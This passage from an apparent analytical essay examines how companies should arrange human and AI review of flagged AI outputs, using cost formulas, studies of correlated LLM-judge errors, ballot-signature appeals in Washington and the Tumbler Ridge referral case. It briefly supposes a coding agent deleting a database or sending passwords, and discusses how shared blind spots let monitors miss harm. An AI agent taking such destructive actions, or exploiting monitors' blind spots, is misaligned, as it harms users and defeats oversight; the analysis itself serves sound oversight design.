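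Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were both on Kohli's panel. The newer models should make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may not be more varied. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers.

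A common precaution is to choose the second model from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and when the researchers read the judgements another way, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. In their formula, shared errors depend on each model's accuracy as well as on the correlation, so a less accurate second model can leave them unchanged even if its errors are less correlated with the first's.

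One encouraging result for groups of models comes from Litvak (2026), who planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. But a majority vote did worse than the best single model on legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best model on 90.5 percent, though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

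The difference probably lies in how the answers are combined. Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it, whereas a vote can discard a correct answer that only one model gave. Several models may therefore help by listing possible problems that a person can quickly confirm, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, and combining the models' reports also combines their false alarms. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, so a group of models may be poor at catching a missing permission check in an agent's code.

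Reviewers who see the model's answer may catch fewer of its mistakes, which would waste the main advantage of having both a person and a model. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people working alone were right on 36.7 percent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while people who saw several possible answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6 percent. On detailed unsafe plans for an agent, accuracy was 89.7 percent without this help and 81.2 percent with it. The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence on deference.

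### How to arrange an independent second review

The software should hide the first reviewer's verdict, notes and identity from the second. But if only blocked outputs get a second review, the second reviewer knows the verdict anyway. The company can avoid this by returning blocked outputs to the general queue as if they were new and assigning them to a different person. In the running example, 135 second reviews would join 1,000 first reviews, so about 12 percent of the queue would be second reviews, and reviewers would have no easy way to tell which.

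Blinding does not help when the case itself is misleading, so the second reviewer should, where possible, have different training or information. In one set of handwriting comparisons, for example, examiners recognised significantly more true matches when they had five pages from the known writer instead of one. In AI review, the second reviewer could see context that the first did not, such as a user's earlier messages or the result of a command's trial run. Different training may also reduce demographic biases that colleagues share. The company should still check the second reviewer's accuracy, because the second reviewer may differ from the first only by making more mistakes.

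Both reviewers should record a verdict before they talk to each other, and the software should keep those verdicts even if a reviewer later changes their mind. Without them, nobody could tell whether the discussion corrected mistakes or talked a reviewer out of a correct verdict. Discussion afterwards is best for things like explaining a piece of slang. Shi and colleagues suggest that reviewers also record a verdict before seeing a model's advice, though they did not test this.

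A third person should settle disagreements, and should judge the case before learning who gave which answer. The software should not simply choose between the two answers itself. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, and found that even the best method of choosing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the more accurate source.

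The company also has to define a disagreement. Handwriting examiners choosing among five conclusions agreed exactly only 40 percent of the time, but they were within one step of each other 84.5 percent of the time. Sending every difference to a third person would mean a third opinion on 60 percent of cases, while sending only differences of two or more steps would mean one on about 16 percent. Escalating only the larger differences would save a lot of work, but it would let through the false matches that a second examiner called "probably written".

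A third reviewer never sees the cases on which the first two agree and are both wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22 percent of questions, compared with the 13 percent expected if their errors had been independent. The company therefore needs to measure how often both reviewers are wrong on the same case. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes this kind of audit for doctors who work with AI models, and notes that current reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require one.

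The measurement is simple if both reviewers judge the same test items. Suppose each reviewer misses 60 of 300 harmful items, and 24 of those are the same items. The second reviewer has repeated 40 percent of the first one's misses, although their overall miss rate is only 20 percent. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the degree of dependence:

*a* = (repeat rate − *k*) ÷ (1 − *k*) = (0.40 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.25

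With only 60 misses, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.4. The company should calculate this value separately for false clears and false blocks, and for different kinds of case. A high value for one kind of case, such as threats in a particular dialect, would suggest that both reviewers lack the same knowledge.

If both reviewers are AI models, a company can detect some of their shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model to judge a claim and its opposite separately. For example, a company could ask each model whether a command would delete live data, and then separately whether it would leave all live data intact. If both models say yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The method misses cases in which both models are consistently wrong, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

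## How to decide whether one reviewer is enough

A second reviewer catches some of the first reviewer's errors, but takes time and introduces new ones. Whether the second review is worthwhile depends on how likely the first verdict is to be wrong and how serious the mistake would be.

### When to re-read a cleared output

Suppose a reviewer has cleared an output, and the company could ask a second person to read it and block it if necessary. On average, the second review pays if:

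*q* × *s* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *g* × *B*

The left side is the expected benefit, where *q* is the chance that the cleared output is harmful, *s* is the chance that the second reviewer catches a harmful output, and *L* is the loss avoided by catching it. On the right, *c* is the cost of the review, *g* is the chance that the second reviewer blocks a harmless output, and *B* is the loss from a false block.

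In the running example, 10 of 865 cleared outputs are harmful, so *q* is about 1.2 percent. Suppose a review costs $2 (five minutes at $24 an hour) and a false block costs $5. Re-reading all 865 outputs costs $1,730. The second reviewer also wrongly blocks 10 percent of the 855 harmless ones, which adds about $428 and brings the total to about $2,158.

If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, the second catches eight of the ten harmful outputs the first missed, at a cost of about $270 each. If the second repeats half of the first reviewer's misses, the second catches only five, at about $430 each. A second review is therefore worth paying for when missing a harmful output would cost more than catching it.

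About four-fifths of this cost is reading time, because the second reviewer has to read 108 cleared outputs for each catch if the reviewers' errors are independent, and 173 if the second reviewer repeats half of the first's misses. The $430 threshold may be slightly too high, because two reviewers who miss the same harmful outputs may also agree more often about harmless ones. If the dependence were equally strong for misses and false alarms, the threshold would fall to about $400.

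The base rate matters far more:

| Base rate | Threshold if errors are independent | Threshold if the second repeats half the misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2,800 | $4,480 |
| 1% | $1,390 | $2,230 |
| 5% | $270 | $430 |
| 20% | $59 | $94 |

A company whose filter flags mostly harmful outputs has more reason to recheck the flagged outputs its reviewer clears than a company whose filter flags almost everything, because each cleared output is more likely to be harmful.

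*L* is the hardest number to estimate, partly because a block may not prevent the harm. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in 2025, the attacker used another. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, despite having a system to detect banned users who return. If a block prevents only half of the harm on average, the harm has to cost about $860 before re-reading pays. A rough estimate is often enough, though. A company that can't decide whether a mistake would cost $5,000 or $50,000 still knows that the cost is well above $430.

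### When to re-read a blocked output

For a blocked output, the second reviewer can release something harmless but may also release something harmful. The matching test is:

(1 − *p*) × *r* × *B* > *c* + *p* × *u* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the block is correct, *r* is the chance that the second reviewer releases the output if it is harmless, and *u* is the chance that they release it if it is harmful.

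The first reviewer in the running example blocks 135 outputs, 95 of them harmless. Re-reading all 135 costs $270. An independent second reviewer releases 85.5 of the harmless ones, which saves about $428, but also releases eight harmful ones. The $158 left after paying for the re-reading covers those eight mistakes only if each costs less than about $20. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's false blocks, the saving falls to about $238, which is less than the cost of re-reading.

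If a false block costs $5 and the reviewers' errors are independent, the company should therefore re-read blocks when a missed harm costs less than $20, and re-read clears when it costs more than $270. Between those figures, neither kind of second review is worth its cost. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's errors, a single review is cheapest as long as a missed harm costs no more than $430.

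Many false blocks cost far more than $5. If a missed harm costs $500 and the two reviewers' errors are independent, re-reading blocks is worthwhile once a false block costs more than about $50. That rises to $90 if the second reviewer repeats half of the first reviewer's errors. Expensive false blocks also make re-reading clears less worthwhile. At $100 per false block, the $430 threshold for re-reading clears rises to about $2,060.

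### Conditions for relying on one reviewer

These tests depend on error rates that a company has to measure, and they assume that reviewers are honest. A single review is adequate if the company can say yes to all of the following:

- Has it recently measured the reviewer's false clears and false blocks on this kind of case? If the reviewer in the running example misses 40 percent of harmful outputs instead of 20, the $430 threshold falls to about $220.
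- Is the expected loss from a false clear below the threshold, or can someone reverse the harm cheaply?
- Do people learn that a reviewer has blocked them, and can they get a mistake corrected before it does much damage?
- Does someone investigate a random sample of decisions, especially clears?
- Does the reviewer have nothing to gain from a wrong verdict? The tests use average error rates, but a bribed reviewer makes mistakes on exactly the cases where somebody will pay for one.

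The audit can be small, but it is much better at measuring harm than at preventing it. If the company in the running example investigates 2 percent of cleared outputs, it will read about 17 for every 1,000 flagged and find roughly one harmful output for every 5,000 flagged, even if its investigators never miss one.

### Appeals in Washington State

An appeal can replace a second reviewer if people use it and it corrects mistakes. Washington's process for correcting rejected ballot signatures is a useful test because researchers have counted how often it works.

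When a county challenges a ballot over its signature, it must contact the voter by letter and, under a 2024 law, by telephone, email and text message whenever possible. González explains that the voter can return a signed form or confirm their identity another way, such as with a driver's licence number or the last four digits of a Social Security number. These numbers are better evidence than another look at the handwriting, because a reviewer who misjudged the signature can't make the same mistake about them.

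*Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that counties challenged about 374,000 ballots over missing or mismatched signatures in the primary and general elections from 2020 to 2024. It puts the share eventually accepted at roughly 60 percent, including ballots that staff accepted on a second look. In earlier data from Allard and colleagues, staff accepted about 15 percent on a second look, and counties accepted another 43 percent after sending the voter a notice. Only about half of the voters who had to respond got their ballots accepted.

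| Voters | Accepted on a second look by staff | Accepted after a notice to the voter | Never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–25 | 10.7% | 36.2% | 53.1% |
| Aged 26–45 | 15.1% | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| Aged 46–65 | 15.7% | 47.8% | 36.5% |
| Aged 66 and over | 17.9% | 55.5% | 26.6% |
| White | 15.2% | 44.9% | 39.9% |
| Black | 15.0% | 36.5% | 48.5% |
| Hispanic | 12.6% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Asian | 11.5% | 37.1% | 51.4% |

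Some of the uncorrected ballots may have been invalid, so the last column doesn't count mistakes. It does show that the voters challenged most often are the least likely to have their challenged ballots corrected. Counties challenged 5.2 percent of ballots from voters aged 18 to 25 and 0.7 percent from voters aged 66 and over. After corrections, about 2.8 and 0.2 percent remained uncorrected. The process prevented many rejections in both groups and narrowed the gap between them from 4.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio between their rates rose from about seven to about fifteen.

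Interviews in Allard, Grumbach and colleagues (2023), *Understanding Patterns and Trends in Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State*, suggest why so many voters don't respond. Several said the notice reached them after the election, when they already knew who had won. Counties sent 46 percent of notices for the 2020 general election, and 67 percent for the 2022 one, after 5 p.m. on the Friday before election day. One voter said the letter "kinda spooked me", and others had no time, forgot, or struggled with a letter written only in English.

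Making corrections easier probably helps, though it does little for voters who don't open the letter. In August 2024, voters in King County corrected 69 percent of challenged ballots, up from the usual rate of about 50 percent. A county spokesperson credited the new option of using identity numbers, according to Public News Service (2024). But the August election was a primary, and primaries tend to attract more experienced voters. In November's presidential election, the statewide rate was only 49.1 percent, the lowest of the ten elections that Allard and colleagues studied and more than 11 points below the 2020 presidential rate.

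The correction process was central to *Vet Voice Foundation v. Hobbs*, a 2025 Washington Supreme Court case on signature checks. The plaintiffs argued that the checks violate the state constitution because they inevitably discard some lawful votes. The court upheld the law as constitutional on its face, "at least when coupled with the increasingly expansive cure system". It reasoned that the law doesn't require election workers to disqualify any valid ballot and that voters can correct a rejection. The ruling was unanimous, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Washington Supreme Court Upholds Signature Verification Process in Vet Voice v. Hobbs*.

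The ruling is weaker evidence that the process works well, because the court accepted officials' sworn statements that the checks stop invalid ballots without requiring the state to prove it with data. The court also paid more attention to whether voters can correct a rejection than to how many do. Two of the plaintiffs said officials had rejected their attempts to correct one. King County's director of elections, Julie Wise, also had her signature challenged, though she was able to correct the problem.

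González acknowledges that counties used signature checks to disqualify more than 170,000 of over 37 million ballots between 2016 and 2022, and that losses on this scale raise "significant constitutional concerns". The opinion leaves room for lawsuits over how the checks work in specific places or cases, and González suggests that different rejection rates between counties or demographic groups might support one. The plaintiffs submitted the 2024 rejection rate but, as the court noted, did not address the correction rate; young voters who sued today could cite both.

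An AI company should judge its appeals process by how many wrongly blocked people have the mistake corrected, and how quickly. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 imply that about 3.5 percent of banned accounts appealed. Most of the users who didn't appeal may have had no grounds to, but some may not have known how or may have thought it wasn't worth the trouble. The company could estimate how many of them were wrongly banned by investigating a random sample of their bans.

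### Why appeals seldom catch false clears

People have a reason to complain when a reviewer wrongly blocks their ballot or account, but when a reviewer lets something harmful through, the person who knows about it is usually the one who benefits.

Even when the victim finds out, it may be too late to remove the forged ballot. A Washington voter who has signed up for text alerts might learn that the county has accepted a ballot they never sent. But once officials accept a signature, they separate the ballot from the envelope that identifies the voter and put it with the others to count, so nobody can tell which ballot was forged.

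The same problem is worse in AI review. The target of a threat usually doesn't know the conversation exists, and a programmer who notices that a coding agent has deleted a database can't recover it by appealing the approval. Other users can report public posts, but few people besides the user ever see a private chat. At Tumbler Ridge, the people harmed by the decision not to call the police could challenge it only after the shooting. Thirty people who had been there sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026 (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*).

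A company that relies on one person to clear outputs has to use audits, instead of appeals, to find outputs that were wrongly cleared. If audits show that cleared outputs of one kind often turn out to be harmful, the company can start sending that kind to a second reviewer.

### The case against reviewing everything twice

The simplest objection to requiring two reviewers for every decision is cost. In the running example, a second review of every output costs $2,000 per 1,000 flagged outputs, while re-reading only the blocked ones costs $270.

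Expert review takes far more time. Linton Mohammed, a handwriting expert who testified for the plaintiffs in the Washington case, said that a certified examiner needs an hour to verify a simple signature, whereas election workers take three seconds for a first look. At an hour each, the 4.1 million ballots in the 2020 general election would have taken about 2,000 examiners a year. Even the 72,000 challenged ballots would have taken about 900 examiners two weeks of full-time work. Brett Bishop, a former state crime laboratory examiner who testified for King County, replied that trained laypeople can judge most ballot signatures competently. If he is right, a county can reserve experts for the few signatures that laypeople can't settle.

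Delay can be a more serious objection to a second reviewer than wages. Suppose a team can complete 1,200 reviews a day and receives 1,000 flagged outputs a day. Reviewing everything twice would require 2,000 reviews a day, so the backlog would grow by 800 every day. Reviewing only the 135 blocked outputs a second time would bring the total to 1,135, which the team could manage, but verdicts would take longer. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time to a verdict is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals), so the average would roughly triple, from 1/200 to 1/65 of a day.

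A company can avoid some of this delay by acting on the first verdict while the second is pending. It might suspend an account at once but wait for a second reviewer before making the ban permanent. This works less well when the first reviewer approves an action. If a coding agent runs a command before the second reviewer has read it, that reviewer may find a problem too late to prevent the harm.

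Two reviewers may also each feel less responsible than a single reviewer would, as Sagan argued about guards. To counter this, a company can score them separately and make one named person responsible for the outcome. The second review would still help unless the reviewers' effort dropped a lot.

These objections are persuasive against reviewing everything twice, but much less so against a second review of the few decisions that could cause great harm, because preventing a serious assault is well worth a few hundred dollars.

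### Three AI decisions

Suppose a coding agent wants to change the structure of a database. A second engineer's time costs $10, and so does a false block. If the error rates are those in the running example and the second engineer repeats half of the first one's misses, a second approval is worth requiring once a mistake would cost more than about $1,900. One person is therefore enough if the database is a test copy that takes half an hour to rebuild, but two people should approve the command if it holds live customer records and a mistake would cost $10,000.

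A tested backup might be even better. If it reduces the loss from $10,000 to $500, a second approval would cost more than it saves, and the backup also helps when both engineers would have missed the problem. But a backup can't undo a command that sends customers' passwords to a stranger, so that command still needs two people to approve it.

Suppose a company permanently bans accounts that break its rules, and missing a user who breaks them costs it $200 on average. A wrongful ban costs $10 if the user quickly wins an appeal and $100 if they never win, so if half of wrongly banned users win quickly and the rest never do, the average cost is $55. If a second reviewer would repeat half of the first reviewer's wrongful bans, having them check bans saves money once a wrongful ban costs more than about $39. This company should therefore have a second person check its bans.

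The company could rely on one reviewer if about two-thirds of wrongly banned users won their appeals, because the average cost would then fall to about $39. That success rate would be hard to reach, given that only about half of Washington's voters succeeded after a notice. Cases the first reviewer clears don't need a second reviewer, because at $55 per wrongful ban, checking them again saves money only if a missed violation costs more than about $1,290.

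*Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026 killed eight people besides the attacker and injured 27. By the time OpenAI banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, far more than two people had considered the case, and some of them had urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, The Decoder reported.

There are two accounts of why OpenAI didn't. According to O'Leary, the case did not meet the threshold of credible and imminent planning. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT.

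The lawsuits allege that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it (Claims Journal, 2026). Bond adds that the suits blame the global affairs team, led by political strategist Chris Lehane, and that OpenAI denies the claims. No court has yet decided which account is right.

A second reviewer would probably not have helped on either account. If the criteria ruled out a referral, a careful second reviewer applying them would have reached the same answer. In the cost test, *s* would be close to zero, so even a very large loss wouldn't justify the review. If leaders overruled a correct recommendation, the reviewers had already caught the problem but lacked the authority to act on it.

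The more useful calculation is how likely violence has to be before a company calls the police. If a wrongful referral costs *B* and a correct one avoids a loss of *L* on average, a referral pays when the probability of violence is above:

*B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

Suppose a wrongful referral does $20,000 of harm through police time, distress and lost privacy. Suppose also that a correct referral prevents $1 million of harm on average, allowing for plans that would have come to nothing and attacks the police would have failed to prevent. The company should then refer anyone whose chance of planning violence is above about 2 percent. A rule that requires credible and imminent planning probably sets a much higher threshold.

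These amounts are open to argument, and many people will object to putting a price on a life or on weeks in detention. OpenAI defended its original decision partly by warning that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade privacy, according to MobileSyrup (2026). The case of the Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in custody shows that a referral can do far more harm than taking up police time. If each wrongful referral were assumed to cost $200,000, the threshold would rise to about 17 percent. Even if its estimates are disputed, a company that writes them down can check whether its criteria match them.

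The company should also keep each reviewer's recommendation alongside the final decision. If reviewers often recommend referrals that managers refuse, the company can investigate those cases and consider who should have the final say. If reviewers rarely recommend a referral in cases that later turn violent, it should look first at the criteria and the reviewers' training.

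## How to spend a limited number of second reviews

The cost test will often justify more second reviews than a company has people to do, so the company has to rank the outputs. Ideally, it would rank them by the expected benefit in that test, but nobody knows the numbers for a single output. The company can instead rank them by the stakes, an automated score, or the first reviewer's doubt or record, or pick at random.

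### Chance, stakes, scores and records

Random selection gives every cleared output the same chance of a second review, so the results show how often reviewers wrongly clear outputs overall. But it finds few harmful outputs. In the running example, only about one in 86 randomly selected outputs would be harmful.

Meta's cross-check system gives some posts an extra review before the company removes them. Since 2020, Meta has ordered most of that queue by the sensitivity of the person or group behind the post, the severity of the alleged violation and the severity of the potential penalty, according to its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Meta uses a separate channel to look for mistakes after a removal. There, it also considers how many people are likely to see the post and how likely the removal is to be wrong, according to the Oversight Board, which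 rules on Meta's moderation decisions. The likelihood of error is important because ranking by stakes alone could use every extra review on serious cases that reviewers nearly always get right. Meta uses both systems to catch mistaken removals, so neither would help find harmful posts that a reviewer had cleared.

The best evidence for using an automated score comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with almost 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 got two readers, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The ASCO Post reports that this reduced the reading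 workload by 44 percent, which implies that about one mammogram in eight got a second reading.

Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, the nearest equivalent to false clears, were 12 percent rarer in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 18 percent. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the better detection may be due more to this help than to the choice of who got a second reader. Still, the trial is good evidence that, with such help, a programme can drop most of its second readings without missing many more cancers.

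Second reviews assigned by a model's score will miss harm that the model underrates. In *ACT as Human* (2025), an AI model scored its own labels for likely errors, and people checked the most doubtful ones. Even with as many checks as wrong labels, some wrong labels went unchecked because the model's scores were imperfect. Adding 10 percent more checks nearly closed the resulting performance gap in four of six datasets.

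A reviewer's record is useful when a few people make most of the mistakes, as in the FBI and Noblis study. But the company needs a separate record for each type of error. Of the eight examiners with the highest false-match rates, five never wrongly excluded a writer, so rechecking their exclusions would have found no errors. Such records also take a long time to build.

### Mistakes that feel easy

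Asking reviewers to mark the verdicts they doubt takes almost no effort, but it would have missed most of the false matches in the handwriting study, because examiners had rated those comparisons easy or very easy. One pair of samples, from twins, drew 23 false matches, counting repeat showings. Examiners rated the comparison easy in 12 of these cases, very easy in seven and difficult in none, so a laboratory that sent only comparisons rated difficult to a second examiner would have caught none of the 23.

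Difficulty ratings miss such errors partly because examiners tended to avoid a definite answer when they had doubts. Hicklin and colleagues report that examiners gave definite conclusions on only 10 percent of the comparisons they rated very difficult and 88 percent of those they rated very easy. The examiners did not suspect most of the mistakes that remained among their definite conclusions.

Choosing answers to recheck by doubt is still better than choosing at random. "Probably written" was wrong 15.4 percent of the time and "written" 6.9 percent. A laboratory that rechecked only the "probably written" answers would recheck about 41 percent of the answers that pointed to the known writer, including about 61 percent of the wrong ones. But it would miss all 114 definite false matches, which are probably the most damaging.

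Reviewers who can only clear or block can't answer "probably", so their stated doubts may be more informative than the examiners' difficulty ratings were. A company can check this by asking reviewers to rate their confidence on test items and counting how many false clears came with high confidence. Until it has those results, it should count doubt as a reason to add a second review but never skip one because the first reviewer was confident.

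### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Test items are expensive to make, so a company may want to learn about its reviewers from real cases whose answers nobody knows. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for this with medical records in mind. Applied to flagged outputs, it works roughly as follows:

1. Treat the majority verdict on each output as the provisional answer.
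2. Estimate each reviewer's false-clear and false-block rates against those answers.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each output is harmful.
4. Re-estimate the error rates from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

The method can give a careful reviewer more weight than two careless ones. Suppose 5 percent of the outputs in a queue are harmful. A careful reviewer blocks 90 percent of harmful outputs and 2 percent of harmless ones, while two careless reviewers each block 60 percent of harmful outputs and 20 percent of harmless ones. If the careful reviewer blocks an output and the other two clear it, the block multiplies the odds that it is harmful by 45 and each clear halves them. The probability that the output is harmful therefore rises from 5 to 37 percent.

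This method needs at least three reviewers. It has to estimate the base rate and two error rates for each reviewer. With two reviewers that makes five unknowns, but their verdicts can combine in only four ways, which gives three independent proportions. With three reviewers there are seven proportions and seven unknowns, so the estimate becomes possible. A company that normally uses one or two reviewers would therefore have to send a sample of outputs to three.

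A more serious weakness is that the method assumes reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they share a blind spot, the method will overestimate their accuracy because they agree. In the test by Kohli, all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 items, and reweighting their votes is very unlikely to recover the right answer to any of these. The method also ignores that some items are harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative called GLAD, which estimates a difficulty for each item but assumes that a person is equally prone to both types of error, a poor assumption for reviewers who lean towards clearing. Either method works better as a supplement to test items than as a replacement for them.

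### Asking for another opinion only where it helps

An extra opinion is worth most when individual opinions are moderately reliable. If three people err independently and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4 percent of the time. But Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) showed in *Get Another Label?* that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best reviewer alone. By their formula, three people who are right 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time reach a correct majority 78.8 percent of the time, so the company would do better to rely on the third person alone.

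Sheng and colleagues also tested ways to choose which items get more labels. Choosing the items on which people disagreed worked badly over time, because it put most of the labels on a small set of contested items and never returned to items on which everyone had agreed on the wrong answer. Agreement can be weak evidence when labels are noisy. If people are right 60 percent of the time and both answers are equally likely beforehand, three matching labels still have a 23 percent chance of being wrong.

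A better method combined two measures of uncertainty, one based on the number of labels on each side and one based on models trained to predict the answer. With labels that were right 60 percent of the time, models trained on the results averaged 79.5 percent accuracy across 12 datasets, compared with 73.7 percent when every item got the same number of labels. However, the researchers simulated the errors and made every item equally difficult. Real reviewers make more of their mistakes on the same hard cases, which would probably reduce the gain.

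More recent work tries to cancel opinions that would add nothing. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, predicted which workers would disagree with the eventual majority on image-labelling tasks, using factors such as how ambiguous the image was and how long the person had been working. In simulations on real work records, cancelling those assignments removed over 35 percent of repeat labels and preserved more than 99.9 percent of majority answers. This could save a lot of money on labelling pictures of pedestrians, but it would be dangerous for coded threats. The one reviewer who knows the code would look likely to disagree with the majority, so the system would cancel that reviewer's opinion.

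### More reviewers per item or more items?

Researchers who test AI models face a similar choice when they have a fixed budget for human ratings. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two models, one slightly worse by design, and looked for the mix of items and raters that reliably revealed the difference with the fewest ratings. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than 10 raters per item.

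*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends rating more items to measure how often a model matches the majority view, and using more raters per item to measure how widely opinions vary.

These simulations treated each rating as independent of the rater's other ratings. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for the same people rating many items in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. On a set of social media comments, this raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 for four of the eight measures. One rater per comment was still the best choice for measuring accuracy. On a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, measuring accuracy required 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation.

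Extra opinions on the same item also quickly become less useful. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) measured how much each additional vote helped to predict another person's label for the emotion in a line of dialogue. Across three datasets, the second additional vote improved the prediction only 32 to 38 percent as much as the first. In *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), agreement scores for image labels rose steeply with the first few raters and levelled off after about six to eight. The scores fell, even with more raters, when the raters were split between two sizable camps with different labelling conventions. A company whose reviewers are split this way needs to settle its policy before paying for more votes.

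A company that wants to know how often its reviewers wrongly clear outputs learns more by carefully checking many outputs once each than by collecting many opinions on a few, because even ten opinions on one conversation cover only that conversation. Getting more opinions per output makes sense when people disagree about what counts as harmful and the company wants to know how widely they disagree.

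If the company wants estimates for several queues, it should give more checks to the uncertain and important ones, but not in full proportion. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, build on a classic rule that makes the number of human labels for each task proportional to:

√(importance × remaining uncertainty ÷ cost per label)

A task with four times the uncertainty therefore gets twice the labels. The method estimates each task's uncertainty as it assigns labels. It matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7 percent fewer labels on synthetic data, but only up to 4.5 percent fewer on a real survey.

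### Allocating 1,000 second reviews

Second reviews need to be split less evenly among queues to catch harmful outputs than to estimate how common they are. Suppose a company can do 1,000 second reviews a week, and each has a 50% chance of catching the problem if the output is harmful. Queue A might contain commands on live customer systems, queue B ordinary flagged conversations, and queue C minor complaints about tone. The expected value of a second review in any queue is the share of its outputs that are harmful, times one half, times the loss avoided by catching a harmful output.

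| Queue | Outputs cleared per week | Harmful share | Loss per harmful output | Value of one second review | Second reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.2% | $50,000 | $50.00 | 400 |
| B | 3,000 | 1.16% | $600 | $3.48 | 550 |
| C | 10,000 | 0.1% | $100 | $0.05 | 0 |

The remaining 50 reviews go to a random sample of all three queues. Wen and colleagues describe the principle behind such a split, which is that if each further review of an item adds less than the one before, the total benefit is greatest when the next review always goes to the item that would gain most from it.

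The 950 targeted reviews prevent about $21,900 of harm a week on average. Spreading all 1,000 reviews at random would prevent about $2,300. Using them all on B, which has the highest harmful share, would prevent about $3,500, even though it would catch 5.8 harmful outputs a week, compared with 3.6 for the targeted reviews. A manager who judged second reviewers by the number of harmful outputs they caught would therefore wrongly move them to B. This would be very tempting, because the 400 reviews of A would catch nothing in about two weeks out of three.

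By the same logic, a third review in A may be worth adding before a second in B. After two reviews, 0.1 percent of A's cleared outputs are still harmful. A third reviewer has to catch only 7 percent of those to be worth more than a second reviewer in B. Harmful outputs that two people have missed are likely to be hard to catch, so a specialist would be a better choice than another generalist.

The company also has to pick 550 of B's 3,000 outputs. If the classifier's 550 highest-scoring outputs contained half of B's harmful ones, reviewing those would prevent about $5,200 of harm a week instead of $1,900. But the company could then no longer use the results to estimate how common harm is in the rest of B, which is one reason to keep a random sample.

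### What 50 random checks can detect

About 0.34 percent of cleared outputs across the three queues are harmful, so a week's sample of 50 has only a 16 percent chance of containing at least one. If it contains none, the true share could still be as high as about 6 percent. One week's sample is therefore too small to give a useful estimate.

A year's sample of 2,600 should contain about nine harmful outputs. Finding nine would put the overall share between roughly 0.2 and 0.7 percent, which is good enough to notice if the company's assumptions are badly wrong. The results for each queue are much less even:

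| Queue | Outputs sampled in a year | Harmful outputs expected | Harmful share still possible if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 0.2 | 3.8% |
| B | 582 | 6.8 | 0.5% |
| C | 1,940 | 1.9 | 0.15% |

The sample provides little information about A, but the company already gives every cleared output in A a second review. The sample is most useful for C, which gets no other checks. Suppose the company investigates whenever the sample turns up three harmful outputs from C within 13 weeks. If the harmful share in C rose tenfold, to 1 percent, the company would have about an 86 percent chance of noticing the rise in the first 13 weeks. Without a rise, it would investigate in only about one 13-week period in 75.

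All these figures assume that the sample's reviewers find every harmful output in it. Ordinary second reviewers, who catch half, would find four or five in a year instead of nine, and the company would think its queues were twice as safe as they are. The sample therefore needs slower, more thorough investigation than the other 950 reviews. The company should track the rate of mistakes as well as their number. Meta's *False Positive Volume* notes that wrongful removals can increase simply because Meta acts on more content.

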